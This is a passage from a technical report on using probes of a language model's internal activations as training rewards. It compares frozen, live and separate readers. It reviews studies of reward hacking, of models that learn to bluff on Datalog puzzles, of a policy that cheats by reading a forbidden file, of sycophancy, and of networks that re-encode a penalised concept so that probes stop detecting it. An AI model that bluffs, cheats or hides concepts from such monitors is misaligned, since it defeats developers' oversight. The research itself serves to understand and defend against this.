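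The task generator shows stronger signs of over-optimisation. The most common topic made up 32% of its code puzzles for the smaller solver before training, while sorting made up about 74% afterwards. One puzzle Wolf and colleagues print as a success sorts a list, builds running totals and returns the last total, which is just the sum of the list. The solver got it right twice in eight attempts, so it counts as useful. Some narrowing is natural when only certain tasks are hard enough, but a solver would learn less from a training set made mostly of such puzzles than the headline rate implies.

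In the software engineering version, the generator and solver were copies of Qwen3.5-27B. The generator inserted bugs into real code, and the solver tried to fix them. On code that the generator had not trained on, the share of bugs that the solver fixed every time fell from 72% to 20%. The share in the target band rose from 10% to 20%, but the share that the solver never fixed rose from 18% to 61%. Most of the change overshot the target, as one would expect if the probe's score partly tracks general difficulty. These results come from a single training run, with 61 bugs before training and 148 after.

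Wolf and colleagues tried several remedies. Taking the lower of two probes' scores reduced the share of the top topic only from 74% to 69% for the smaller solver, and the share of useful tasks fell from 20.0% to 17.3%. They got a better result by training an extra probe on valid tasks that the probe had scored highly but that missed the target band, along with a sample of the repetitive puzzles, and again using the lower of the two scores. The top topic then accounted for 32% of puzzles, about the same as before training, and 15.3% of tasks were useful. When they used the extra probe alone, the generator switched to very easy string puzzles, and only 1.8% of its tasks were useful. They tested the combination with one training run per variant. It also requires new solver attempts, which reduces the saving from labelling tasks only once.

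The same weakness can appear without training, when the reward is used only to select actions. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a simulator experiment with Octo-Base, a robot control model. The reward came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features were associated with success in a small pilot. The researchers had the model propose several short sequences of movements and executed the one whose features scored highest. The chosen sequences had much higher internal rewards than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. It succeeded in all four with the unmodified model and in three with the researchers' sampling procedure without feature selection.

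No weights changed in this experiment, so altered representations cannot explain the gap between reward and success. But four episodes are very few, and the unmodified model left no room for improvement. Choosing sequences at random also succeeded once in four, so the selection procedure itself may have lowered the success rate. Sequences with much higher internal reward succeeded no more often than randomly chosen ones.

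Selection with a frozen model can also work. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to predict eventual success from the activations of Pi0.5, another robot model. On a plate-pushing task, their selector raised success from 26.7% to 44.3% over 300 episodes by choosing among 16 candidate movements, while choosing among them at random gave 33.7%. But the selector also tried each candidate in the simulator. It preferred any that completed the task and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score, so the comparison doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the simulator's. On a drawer-opening task, the same selector beat random choice by only 2 points, which is within the noise.

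## Whether the reader measures the text or the author's own state

When the training program passes a finished biography through a frozen copy, the copy computes the same activations as if it had written the text itself, so the probe scores how the copy represents the claims. With a live reader, if the program computes the score before the next update, the probe reads the same activations from which the policy chose its words. The two readings agree at the start of training but can diverge as the policy is updated, and how much that matters depends on the concept.

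Whether the reader measures the text or the author's own state matters little for harmful wording. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous regardless of the state of the network that produced them, and Fel and colleagues note that a model that sees an output can usually measure a concept that shows in it. The distinction matters more for lying, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The same sentence can therefore be a lie from one author and a mistake from another. Intending an outcome and relying on a cue also depend on facts about the author that the text may not reveal.

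Reading the author's state can also flag harmless text. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise it as harmful, and Fel and colleagues cite evidence that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal. A penalty on the harmfulness direction could therefore fall on a polite refusal. With an attached score, training would directly weaken the recognition that the refusal depends on, whereas with a frozen copy the penalty could only change what the policy writes.

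### A fact that the policy learned after the copy was saved

Suppose a developer saves the copy and then trains the policy on a corrected archive, and the policy learns that a little-known player was born in 1898. The copy still has the older date, 1896. When the policy writes 1898, the frozen reader returns 0.8 for "contains a false claim" and the live reader returns 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) With the penalty strength of 0.5 used earlier, the frozen reader takes 0.40 off the reward for a true claim, while the live reader takes off 0.05. Freezing stops the reading from drifting, but it also leaves the copy without knowledge that the policy has since gained in training.

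Reinforcement learning alone gives a policy few ways to learn new facts. If the policy looks something up during a task, the retrieved text becomes part of the transcript, so the frozen copy can process it too. A gap between the policy and the copy is more likely when the developer adds new documents to training, or when a long run teaches the policy a skill that the copy never had, such as spotting an invalid proof.

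Giving a second network the policy's activations, instead of only its text, does not guarantee that it measures the policy's own state. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a second language model, the verbalizer, receives a target model's activations and answers questions about them in words. They first showed that a common test cannot distinguish the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. On questions such as a country's currency, a Llama model given only the input text got 64% right on average, the same as the better of the two methods they tested.

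The researchers then fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, which taught it facts the verbalizer lacked. Both methods scored zero on every attribute. In the reverse test, they taught the invented facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. A faithful description of the target's activations would have scored zero, but the methods gave the invented answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but only the verbalizer could have supplied the values. When the target learned attributes that contradicted the verbalizer's associations with a name, the answers matched those associations better than the target's facts.

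These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters. A linear probe can hold far less knowledge of its own than a verbalizer, which is a whole language model, so a score the probe reads from the policy's activations more plausibly reflects the policy. A frozen copy that receives only text provides weaker evidence of the policy's state than the verbalizer did, because the copy's readout can reflect only its own knowledge, applied to the policy's words.

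### A falsehood that the copy scores as true

In the same example, the policy can instead write the outdated date, 1896. The frozen reader returns 0.1 for this date and the live reader returns 0.8, so under the frozen reader the wrong date gets 0.35 more reward than the right one. Training would push the policy to state a date that is represented as false in its own activations, even though the developer added the probe to make the model more truthful.

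If the policy never learned the right date, both readers return 0.1 for 1896, and the claim is an honest mistake. A detector for lying should give it a low score and a detector for falsehood a high one, but neither network has the information a falsehood detector needs. That information has to come from an outside check, such as a web search. Lying and falsehood therefore need different detectors, even though a developer might use the same probe for both.

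A frozen reader does much better when the starting model already represented the truth and training taught the policy to say something false. It can penalise the false statement because its own representation has not changed. It cannot show whether the policy still represents the truth, because that requires the trained policy's activations.

### What a bluffing model still represents

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models under rewards that can favor bluffing. Their main task uses propositional Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. Each puzzle lists facts, rules and a goal, and the model has to decide whether the goal follows. It can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow, and a program checks the proof or list. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, b for a DERIVABLE answer without a valid proof, r for a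 valid list and 0 for an invalid list.

No proof exists for an underivable puzzle, so answering DERIVABLE there is a bluff, and it always earns b. The starting model, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, produced a valid list in 77% of its honest attempts on puzzles whose proofs are two levels deep. If r equals b, an honest attempt earns 0.77b on average and a bluff earns b. In general, a bluff earns more when p·r/b is below 1, where p is the success rate of honest attempts. Ten runs that started from this model with p·r/b below 1 collapsed, and by the end the models gave the honest verdict on at most 1% of held-out underivable puzzles. Six of the ten used a control reward that rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting model's success rate, whether or not the list was valid.

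Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether the collapsed models still distinguished the two kinds of puzzle. They fitted a linear probe for derivability on the starting model's activations at the last token of the prompt. The training program made each underivable puzzle by changing one statement in one rule of a derivable puzzle, so the probe could not rely on length or the number of rules. It was 99% accurate on held-out puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models, and also fitted a new probe at every checkpoint. They call the unchanged probe "frozen", but it reads the trained network, so in this report's terms it is part of a live reader. They used the probes only for measurement, not as a reward.

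The table gives the range across runs at the last checkpoint. "Collapsed" means at most 20% honest verdicts and "honest" means at least 60%.

| Puzzles and outcome | Honest verdicts | Refitted probe, accuracy | Original probe, accuracy | Original probe, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, collapsed | 0–1% | 97.5–98.8% | 50.8–72.5% | 0.92–0.99 |
| Two levels, honest | 68–100% | 97.5–99.6% | 91.2–99.6% | 0.99–1.00 |
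| Three levels, collapsed | 0–20% | 88.3–90.4% | 50.8–65.8% | 0.90–0.95 |
| Three levels, honest | 71–97% | 88.8–91.2% | 85.0–92.1% | 0.97–0.98 |

The refitted probe separates derivable from underivable puzzles nearly as accurately in collapsed models as in honest ones, so the distinction survived the training that removed it from the answers. The original probe also still ranks most underivable puzzles below derivable ones, but it labels any puzzle scoring above zero as derivable, and its accuracy falls because the scores shifted upward. In the collapsed two-level runs, the average score of underivable puzzles ended between +2 and +13, compared with −9 to −18 in the honest runs. The original probe labelled 55–98% of underivable puzzles as derivable, in line with the models' answers.

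The task reward alone caused this drift, without any probe penalty. The analysis of detached scores predicted this side effect for cases where the same weights choose the words and represent the concept. A penalty for answering DERIVABLE when this live reader scored the puzzle as underivable would have missed 55–98% of the bluffs at the end of those runs, although adding it would have changed how the runs went. A frozen copy would have stayed 99% accurate because the text of the puzzles doesn't change. On three-level puzzles, however, the original probe was only 90% accurate on the starting model, and a frozen reader would have repeated those errors throughout training. Refitting the probe on the trained models didn't help there, even though training had made them better at writing valid lists.

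A refitted probe learns from correct labels, so its accuracy shows only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that the model uses it when choosing a verdict. The original probe is better evidence of bluffing because it required no new labels, but it doesn't show use either. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) suggests that some gaps of this kind occur because the model's cutoff between YES and NO is badly placed. It describes a model that answered YES on every trial, although a probe could separate valid from sabotaged conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. Most of that signal had reached the output, where the difference between the model's scores for YES and NO ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Putting four worked examples in the prompt shifted the scores and raised accuracy to 82%.

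The collapsed Datalog models' scores similarly shifted past a cutoff while their order stayed mostly intact, though in that case the reward had reinforced the shift. "Bluffing" is a fair name for the behaviour, but the probes do not establish an intention to deceive.

### An acceptable answer for a forbidden reason

Suppose the policy screens job applications and rejects a woman's, commenting that she lacks management experience. The policy would have accepted a man with the same record. But the comment is polite and contains nothing false or harmful, so neither of the probes discussed so far would flag it.

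Fel and colleagues use résumé screening to distinguish rules about expression, which limit the concepts a model's outputs or activations may contain, from rules about reliance, which limit what the model may base an output on. Under a reliance rule, the screener may represent the applicant's gender, but its score should stay the same if only the gender changes. They argue that one can check this only by examining the trained model's own computation. An outside judge may notice the applicant's gender on the résumé without knowing whether it affected the score.

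A frozen copy has the same limitation as that judge. If a fair screener and a biased one write the same comment about the same applicant, the copy receives identical text and returns identical readouts. An ordinary live probe probably wouldn't distinguish them either, because it would find gender in the activations of both screeners, who process the same résumé. Reliance is about how the representation affects the decision, so measuring it requires changing the representation and seeing how the decision responds.

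Fel and colleagues turn this into a training penalty. They split the network at one layer. The lower part computes the activation z, and the upper part turns z into a decision score h(z), such as the log-odds of inviting the applicant to an interview. They also need a direction v along which the activations change with gender, usually the difference of averages described earlier. One version of the penalty measures the slope of h along v. Others remove the component of z along v, or swap it with another applicant's, and measure how much h changes. They square the result, average it over examples and add it to the loss.

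If the decision score is h(z) = k·z + c, its slope along the gender direction v is k·v. If k·v = 0.3, moving the gender component from −1 to +1 changes the score by 0.6, and the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. Training can bring the penalty to zero by changing k until k·v = 0. A probe can still read the gender component from the activation, but the decision no longer uses it.

This penalty does not work on a frozen copy. The copy has its own z and h, both with fixed weights, so the slope for a given résumé is constant and its gradient with respect to the policy's weights is zero. Used as a reward, the slope would measure how much the copy relies on gender, not how much the policy does. The developer could take v from the copy, since v is only a list of numbers, but h has to belong to the policy and the gradient has to flow through it. A reliance penalty therefore requires direct access to the policy's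 internals, which a frozen reader removes.

That access makes the penalty effective but also gives the policy ways to avoid it. Fel and colleagues tested the penalty on an image classifier that separates landbirds from waterbirds. Every landbird in the training set appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so the network could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, while penalties on the last layer reached 93% to 97.7%. When they kept the direction v fixed, the network began to encode the background along a different direction. Recomputing v every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%. Under some versions of the penalty, the original background probe remained almost perfectly accurate, but under the versions with the highest classification accuracy,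 the probe's accuracy fell towards chance.

A direction that detects a concept well can also be a poor one to penalise in training. When only the classifier on top of a frozen image network was trained, penalising the difference-of-averages direction gave about 90% worst-group accuracy, compared with about 80% for the direction of a fitted probe.

Fel and colleagues also applied the penalty to sycophancy, measured as how often a model abandons its answer when the user objects. OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, became more sycophantic while training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A language model judge labelled less than 1% of the data as sycophantic, mostly in the rejected answers. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe had flagged helped only slightly. Penalising the preference score's reliance on the sycophancy direction kept sycophancy near its earlier level and preserved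 most of the benchmark gains. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, although only one version of the penalty did well, and those that added noise or swapped components did not. Inspecting the training texts was not enough, but an outsider could still have detected the sycophancy in the trained model's conversations, which is where the researchers measured it.

### Testing reliance from outside

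The claim that only the model's own computation can show reliance is strongest when a judge sees a single résumé and decision. Someone who can rerun the screener can change the applicant's gender and compare the two scores. This test uses the screener's computation but requires no access to its activations or gradients, and a developer could subtract the difference in scores from the reward as a plain number. Each comparison needs extra runs, and the edit has to change only gender, which names, clubs and career breaks may also indicate. If the edit misses one of those cues, the biased screener can keep using it.

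Another model can also learn a policy's dependencies from enough such comparisons. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answers. In separate runs, each model learned from data about itself and from the same kind of data about the other. Each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so the experiment gave no evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses a study of the weights behind a model's choices and argues that an observer can estimate these weights by sampling many choices, so the model's access to them is privileged only compared with an observer who sees a single context.

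A frozen reader that scores one answer at a time is such an observer. Showing the copy several answers to edited prompts could let it detect that the decisions differ, but the detection would then come from comparing the answers, which a few lines of code could do without a probe.

### Which concepts each reader can score

The table assumes that the probe is accurate for the starting model. A live probe must also stay accurate as the policy changes, and the Datalog runs show that it may not.

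| Concept | Frozen copy | Live probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful wording | Yes | Yes |
| False claim that the starting model represented as false | Yes | Yes, if the policy still represents it as false |
| Claim whose truth the policy learned during training | No, and it may penalise the truth | Possibly, if the policy encodes the new fact along the same direction |
| Falsehood that both networks represent as true | No | No |
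| Lie or bluff | Only as a false claim, without separating lies from mistakes | In principle, by comparing the statement with the policy's representation |
| Unstated intention | No, unless the text gives it away | In principle, with a probe fitted to detect intentions |
| Reliance on a forbidden cue | Not from a single answer | Not from a probe alone |

Intention is the least certain case. If a policy plants a subtle bug in a program, a frozen copy may detect the bug but can't distinguish sabotage from carelessness unless the policy has written out its plan. A live probe might be able to, but researchers would first need examples with known intentions to fit it. Bottman and Oblomkov could check whether a goal was derivable, but even then their probes could not show why the model answered as it did.

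A developer may not need the author's state to train against lying. Penalising every claim that the starting model recognises as false also penalises the lies among those claims, and if the aim is truthful text, it matters little that some of them were mistakes. The live reading adds most when the policy has learned more than its frozen copy, or when the developer wants to know whether training has produced a model that says things it represents as false.

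## Readers from other models and copies updated during training

A frozen copy keeps the policy's knowledge and mistakes from the start of training. A developer who finds this too limiting can read from another, perhaps larger, model or update part of the reader during training. In the table, as before, φ is the reader network's weights, θ is the policy's current weights and θ_0 is its starting weights. The developer chooses the intervals C and K.

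| Design | Network | Probe | How the policy's drift reaches the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | φ = θ_0 | fixed | It doesn't |
| Separate model | φ = another model's weights, never updated | fitted to that model's activations, then fixed | It doesn't |
| Frozen network, refitted probe | φ = θ_0 | refitted every K steps on the policy's recent answers | Only through the text of those answers |
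| Synchronised copy | φ ← θ every C steps | fixed, or refitted at each copy | All at once, at each copy |
| Averaged copy | φ ← ρφ + (1 − ρ)θ at every step, with ρ just below 1 | fixed or refitted | Gradually |
| Live network, refreshed direction | φ = θ | recomputed every K steps | Immediately, until the next refresh corrects for it |

### A reader from another model

Fel and colleagues used a separate reader when training Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy could cheat by opening a file that the prompt told it not to read. In one version of the experiment, the training program passed each transcript through a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, and compared the activation at every token with a direction for cheating. It kept the highest score in the transcript, standardised it within a group of 32 attempts and subtracted a multiple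 of the result from the reward. The multiple was at most 0.4 and shrank to zero when every attempt in the group had earned the same reward. The paper calls this reader a "frozen base", although it is a different model from the policy.

A reader built on a larger model needs a direction fitted to that model's own activations, because a direction fitted to the policy has no meaning in another network. Updates to the policy's weights don't change this reader, just as they don't change a frozen copy. Its advantage over a frozen copy of the starting policy is that it may recognise some false claims that the policy represented as true, which the copy would miss.

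The earlier semantic evasion example shows how much a larger reader could help. The original reader missed false claims that made up 10% of the policy's output, and the stronger optimisation setting (β = 0.1) raised the total share of false claims from 50% to 61%. If a larger reader misses only 2%, the same formula gives a total share of 30%. But if β falls to 0.05, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, the share rises to 69% even with the larger reader. A more accurate reader therefore allows more, but not unlimited, optimisation before the policy's outputs get worse.

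A separate reader also needs its own memory and forward passes, which add up when it has nearly four times as many parameters. It may represent the concept differently, so the developer has to validate the probe again on the policy's text. If the separate model is smaller or older than the policy, it may also encode fewer facts, which would repeat the problem of the player born in 1898, where a frozen copy penalised the corrected birth date.

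Fel and colleagues also tested the Countdown models on chess puzzles with a similar forbidden file. The model trained with the separate reader solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48–60% for the models trained with readings from the policy itself. The separate reader was larger, had different weights and stayed fixed, so the experiment can't show which of these differences produced the better result.

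### Vision-language models as rewards for agents

In 2023, researchers who train agents on images tried using CLIP as a frozen outside reader. CLIP is trained to give an image and a matching caption similar vectors. In the simplest version, described in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the developer writes a short prompt describing the goal, and the reward at each step is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the current scene. The prompt's vector serves as the probe, so the developer needs no labelled examples. These rewards correlated highly with the environments' true rewards, and they improved when the researchers rendered the scenes with more realistic textures. That suggests the readings were less reliable for images unlike CLIP's training data.

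Two months later, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, trained agents on rewards from the CLIP family in two visual domains. Larger models gave more accurate rewards, which produced more capable agents. This is the best evidence here for using a larger reader, though it concerns visible goals such as reaching a described scene. *FuRL* (2024) calls such models "fuzzy rewards" in its subtitle and starts from the difficulties of earlier attempts.

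By 2026, researchers were applying the same principle to language models, using fitted probes instead of a caption's vector. Examples include the Countdown run and the frozen-copy designs of Prasad and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues.

### Sharing weights between the policy and the reward model

Researchers using reinforcement learning from human preferences had to choose between shared and separate networks much earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. They trained a reward model to predict which of four outputs people chose as the best. The reward model and the policy started from the same language model weights, with a new linear layer added to the reward model, but the researchers trained them as separate networks.

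"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports several failed attempts to combine the reward model and the policy into one network with two output layers. Sharing a network would have saved a forward pass, and the researchers hoped that training the policy would also improve the reward model and keep it strong enough that the policy couldn't exploit it. But they had at most 60,000 human labels for the reward model and 2 million training episodes for the policy. To keep the shared network good at both jobs, they would have had to repeat the same labels many times, and the reward model would have overfitted to them.

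A shared network of this kind is a live reader that also trains on its own labels. Its failure is a reason to separate the networks, but Ziegler and colleagues describe a shortage of data, whereas the concern with concept rewards is that the policy may evade them. They don't report whether sharing made the reward easier to evade.

A reward model trained only on the starting model's text may judge the trained policy's text badly, so they also kept collecting labels on the policy's new outputs and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. Each time, they discarded the old reward model, added a new randomly initialized linear layer to the starting language model, and trained it for one pass over all the labels collected so far. The reward model was therefore updated as the policy's text changed, but it never used the policy's weights.

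The benefit depended on the task. With 60,000 labels, human judges compared summaries from the regularly updated setup with those from a policy whose reward model had seen only the starting model's text. They preferred the updated setup's summaries 64% of the time on Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% of the time on news articles. The two setups were about equal on the two writing styles, where 5,000 labels were enough. The researchers warn that results varied considerably between training runs, so some of the gap on summaries may be noise.

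Retraining the reader did not correct errors in the labels. The summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The human judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the judges mainly checked for copying because it is quick to check, and say that continuous data collection made the problem harder to notice. They recommend training the reward model on one batch of labels, freezing it while the policy trains, and then collecting another batch from the new policy.

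*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) similarly retrains the reward model on the policy's own outputs and then trains the policy again with the new reward model. It does this because answers tend to grow longer during policy training, which takes them away from the data the reward model learned from.

The equivalent for a concept reward is to keep the network frozen and refit only the probe on the policy's recent answers. Refitting can close gaps the policy has begun to exploit, such as a kind of false claim the probe keeps missing. But each refit needs new labels, so the developer of the biography writer would have to run the web-search grader again.

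### Target networks in deep Q-learning

A periodically updated copy has a longer history in Q-learning, a method in which a network Q estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s. After the agent receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the network's estimate should match the target

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′ and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The trouble is that the same network supplies both the estimate and the target. An update that raises the estimate for one state also tends to raise it for similar states, including s′, so the target moves away as the estimate approaches it. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls this a "runaway target".

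A network with a single weight w shows the effect. It estimates the value of one state as w and of the next state as 2w. The reward is zero, γ is 0.9, and the network trains only on the step from the first state to the second. The correct value is zero, but the target is 1.8w, which is larger than the estimate whenever w is positive. If each update closes half the gap, w goes from 1 to 1.4, 1.96, 2.74 and 3.84, and never stops growing.

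*Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022) describes how Mnih and colleagues addressed this in 2015 in the Deep Q-Network. They added a target network, which starts with the same weights as the main network and computes the targets. It stays unchanged for C steps, and then the program copies the main network's current weights into it. In the example, a target network holds the target at 1.8 for four updates, so w reaches 1.75 instead of 3.84. The next copy raises the target to 3.15, so here the target network slows the runaway growth but doesn't stop it.

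A program can blend a little of the current network into the copy at every step instead of copying all the weights at once, using the rule for the averaged copy in the table above. With ρ = 0.99, the old weights' share in the copy halves about every 69 steps. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) lists another option, in which two networks have symmetric roles and each learns from the other's estimates.

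How slowly the target should move is still unsettled. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) smooths the targets by giving the newest one a weight of α. In the standard analysis, each iteration multiplies the error by at most γ, and smoothing raises this factor to 1 − α + αγ. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, a guaranteed halving of the error takes about 693 iterations instead of 69. In most of the experiments, unsmoothed targets gave the fastest convergence and the best final performance, though slower-moving targets may help when the network approximates the values poorly. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) adds that the usual theory does not fully explain why target networks stabilise training, despite strong evidence that they do.

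Two features carry over to concept rewards. The policy trains against a fixed objective between updates to the copy, and the program treats the target as a constant when it computes gradients, which is the same as detaching a score.

The reason for updating the copy applies less well to concept readers. A target network starts with random weights, so its first targets are nearly worthless, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that learning cannot progress if the target never changes. A concept reader is useful from the start because the developer has already tested the probe. Each target in Q-learning also includes a real reward from the environment, so later copies contain information that earlier ones lacked. Copying the policy into a concept reader adds no comparable information about which claims are false, unless training has also taught the policy new facts. Q-learning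 trains the network to match the target, whereas a concept reward trains the policy to get a good score from the reader, so training will amplify reader errors that raise the score.

### One cycle of a synchronised copy

None of the concept-reward designs compared at the start of the report synchronises its reader with the model being trained. Prasad and colleagues did replace a copy during training, but they used it only as the reference for their divergence penalty. The biography example shows what could happen if a developer updated the reader as well.

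At the start, the copy and the policy are identical. The biography that credits Babe Ruth with twelve titles has a readout of 0.9 and a reward of 0.55, while the honest one has a reward of 0.75. For the next few hundred updates, the program scores every answer with the copy, and the policy writes fewer false claims. These updates also change the policy's layers below the probe, and the policy's readout for the twelve-titles sentence falls to 0.6. This doesn't affect the reward yet because the copy's readout is still 0.9.

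Then the program copies the policy's weights into the reader. The sentence and the probe are unchanged, but the readout is now 0.6 and the false biography's reward rises to 0.70, which reduces the honest biography's lead from 0.20 to 0.05. Over the next interval, the policy trains against this weaker penalty, and the readout from its own weights falls to 0.4. After the second copy, the false biography earns 0.80 and beats the honest one. The drops accumulate because each new copy starts from the last drifted readout, and nothing returns it to 0.9.

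The rate of false claims also depends on how often the reader is updated. In the earlier two-number model with shared weights, the rate settled at 12% under a detached live reader and fell towards zero under a frozen one. With a copy every two updates, it also settles at 12%. With a copy every ten updates, the rate has fallen to 5.9% by the first copy. The policy's own score for a false claim is then below zero, so the new reader applies no penalty and the rate stays at 5.9%. If false claims also earn the bonus of 0.2, the rate is 7.6% at the first copy and climbs back to 10.2% over the next ten updates, because the bonus remains while the penalty is gone.

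The developer can reduce the damage by refitting the probe on each new copy, using a fixed set of biographies with known labels. This would have helped on Bottman and Oblomkov's two-level Datalog puzzles, where refitted probes stayed accurate after the original failed. A probe refitted on a recent copy could also detect facts that the policy learned during training, which is the best argument for synchronising. But refitting only works if the network still encodes the distinction, and it relies on the old labelled texts resembling what the policy now writes.

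### Refreshing the direction on Waterbirds

A developer can also leave the network live and refresh only the direction that the probe reads. Fel and colleagues studied this with the waterbird classifier described earlier. They used an attached penalty on the classifier's reliance on the background, not a reinforcement learning reward, so the experiment tests whether a direction can keep up with a changing network but not how well a refreshed reward works.

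The direction is the average difference between the network's activations for 64 birds on a land background and the same 64 birds on a water background. Computing it requires no bird labels, and it can be recomputed at any time by running the same 128 images through the current network.

Because the background had moved away from a fixed direction, they refreshed the direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps, with ten runs for each interval. The rise in worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%, mentioned earlier, followed the first refresh in the 50-step runs and lasted. The 85% is therefore the same runs' accuracy before that refresh, not the result of a separate run without refreshes. With longer intervals, the decision's reliance on the background dropped at each refresh and then grew back, while accuracy dipped further after each refresh and went longer without improving.

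The paper's linear model explains why the refresh has to outpace the drift. In it, the developer removes the unwanted feature from the representation entirely, which corresponds to a very strong penalty. The task loss then rises because the feature was helping to predict the labels. Gradient updates start rebuilding the feature at the next step, along a direction that the output layer already reads. The speed of this rebuilding depends on the learning rate and on how much the missing feature would reduce the loss, not on how cleanly the developer removed it.

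Suppose the network recovers 1% of its remaining lost reliance per step. Ten steps after a refresh it has recovered about 10%, after 50 steps about 40%, and after 500 steps over 99%. A developer who refreshes every 500 steps would therefore spend most of the run penalising a direction the network no longer needs. Each refresh also raises the loss, which restarts the rebuilding.

In their sycophancy experiment, Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction every ten steps and blended it equally with the previous one. This averages the direction over time, much as an averaged copy does with a model's weights. After four refreshes, the original direction contributes only about 6% of the blend. But the direction turned by less than half a degree in the first 50 steps, and the penalty also worked with a direction that they never refreshed. Whether refreshing is necessary depends on how quickly the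 direction for a particular concept changes.

Refreshing too often can cause a different problem. In a small simulated network, Fel and colleagues repeatedly found the direction of an unwanted feature and removed it. When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the network rebuilt the feature in a form that a linear probe could read, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of at least 0.90. When they did it every ten steps or more often, the linear probe's R² stayed below 0.02, but training slowly built a nonlinear encoding from which a small nonlinear network could recover the feature almost perfectly. The simulated network also kept using the feature, since its accuracy right after a fresh removal was 0.80, and the best possible accuracy without the feature was 0.652.

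These results come from a single simulated run in which the task strongly favoured the unwanted feature and the intervention removed it. A detached reward gives training no direct incentive to move the concept, so its direction may drift more slowly and allow a wider range of refresh intervals. The developer can measure the drift by passing a fixed set of labelled texts through the policy every few steps and checking how well the current direction still separates them. A nonlinear probe on the same texts can detect a concept that a linear probe no longer picks up.

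## Keeping the reward from changing the weights that hold the concept

Refreshing a probe's direction repairs its reading after training has moved it. A developer could instead keep the reader live and let the reward update only weights that the reading does not depend on. Let β be the weights that compute the probed activation and δ the weights that turn that activation into words or actions. As shown earlier, one update changes the score of a fixed text by about −η ∇s·G, where η is the step size, ∇s is the gradient of the score and G is the gradient from the reward. If the reward may update only δ, G is zero for every weight in β. The score does not depend on δ, so ∇s is zero for every weight in δ, and the product ∇s·G is zero. No change to δ, however large, can alter the score of a fixed text.

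A stop-gradient on the score doesn't prevent the reward from changing β. A frozen copy does, but it can't learn. In this setup, β can still learn from something other than reward, such as predicting new documents. When the developer adds the corrected archive that gives the little-known player's birth year as 1898, the reader can learn the new date along with the policy.

### Byrnes's argument from the brain

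Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued for a design of this kind in February 2026. He accepts the usual objection that training on a reading of a model's internals teaches the model to defeat the reading. But he thinks the human brain trains on such readings and largely avoids this problem.

Byrnes's argument starts from the claim that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts. He regards the difference between them as common sense, since people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. This shows that beliefs and desires are different states, but not that they are stored in different places. Active inference, a neuroscience theory he dismisses, treats goals as a kind of prediction, which would make the two much harder to separate.

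He adds that the brain updates beliefs to make better predictions and desires in response to reward. This is also a claim about the brain, and the whole argument depends on it. If reward also trained beliefs, people could come to believe whatever felt good, and reward could distort the reading as easily as it can distort a probe on an ordinary policy.

Byrnes then describes desires as a linear score over beliefs. The brain represents a plan as a pattern z, and the desires give it a value w·z, which is positive for attractive plans and negative for unattractive ones. He calls this an oversimplified toy model, but the conclusion would also hold for a nonlinear score if its weights were separate from those that compute z.

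The remaining premise is that some rewards are read from beliefs. A person can feel distress on learning that a distant friend is suffering, without seeing or hearing the friend. Byrnes infers from this that an innate reward signal responds to patterns in the person's learned model of the world. One reader doubted this and suggested that the brain might track simple spatial facts this way, such as whether an object has reached its destination, but not other people's mental states. The example shows that beliefs can cause feelings, but not that those feelings then act as a training signal.

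If all this is right, a reward read from beliefs changes w but not the computation of z, so no gradient directly undermines the reading. The calculation with β and δ above shows this for any system with the same separation. A developer could therefore build such a system even if Byrnes is wrong about the brain, but the brain would no longer be evidence that the design works.

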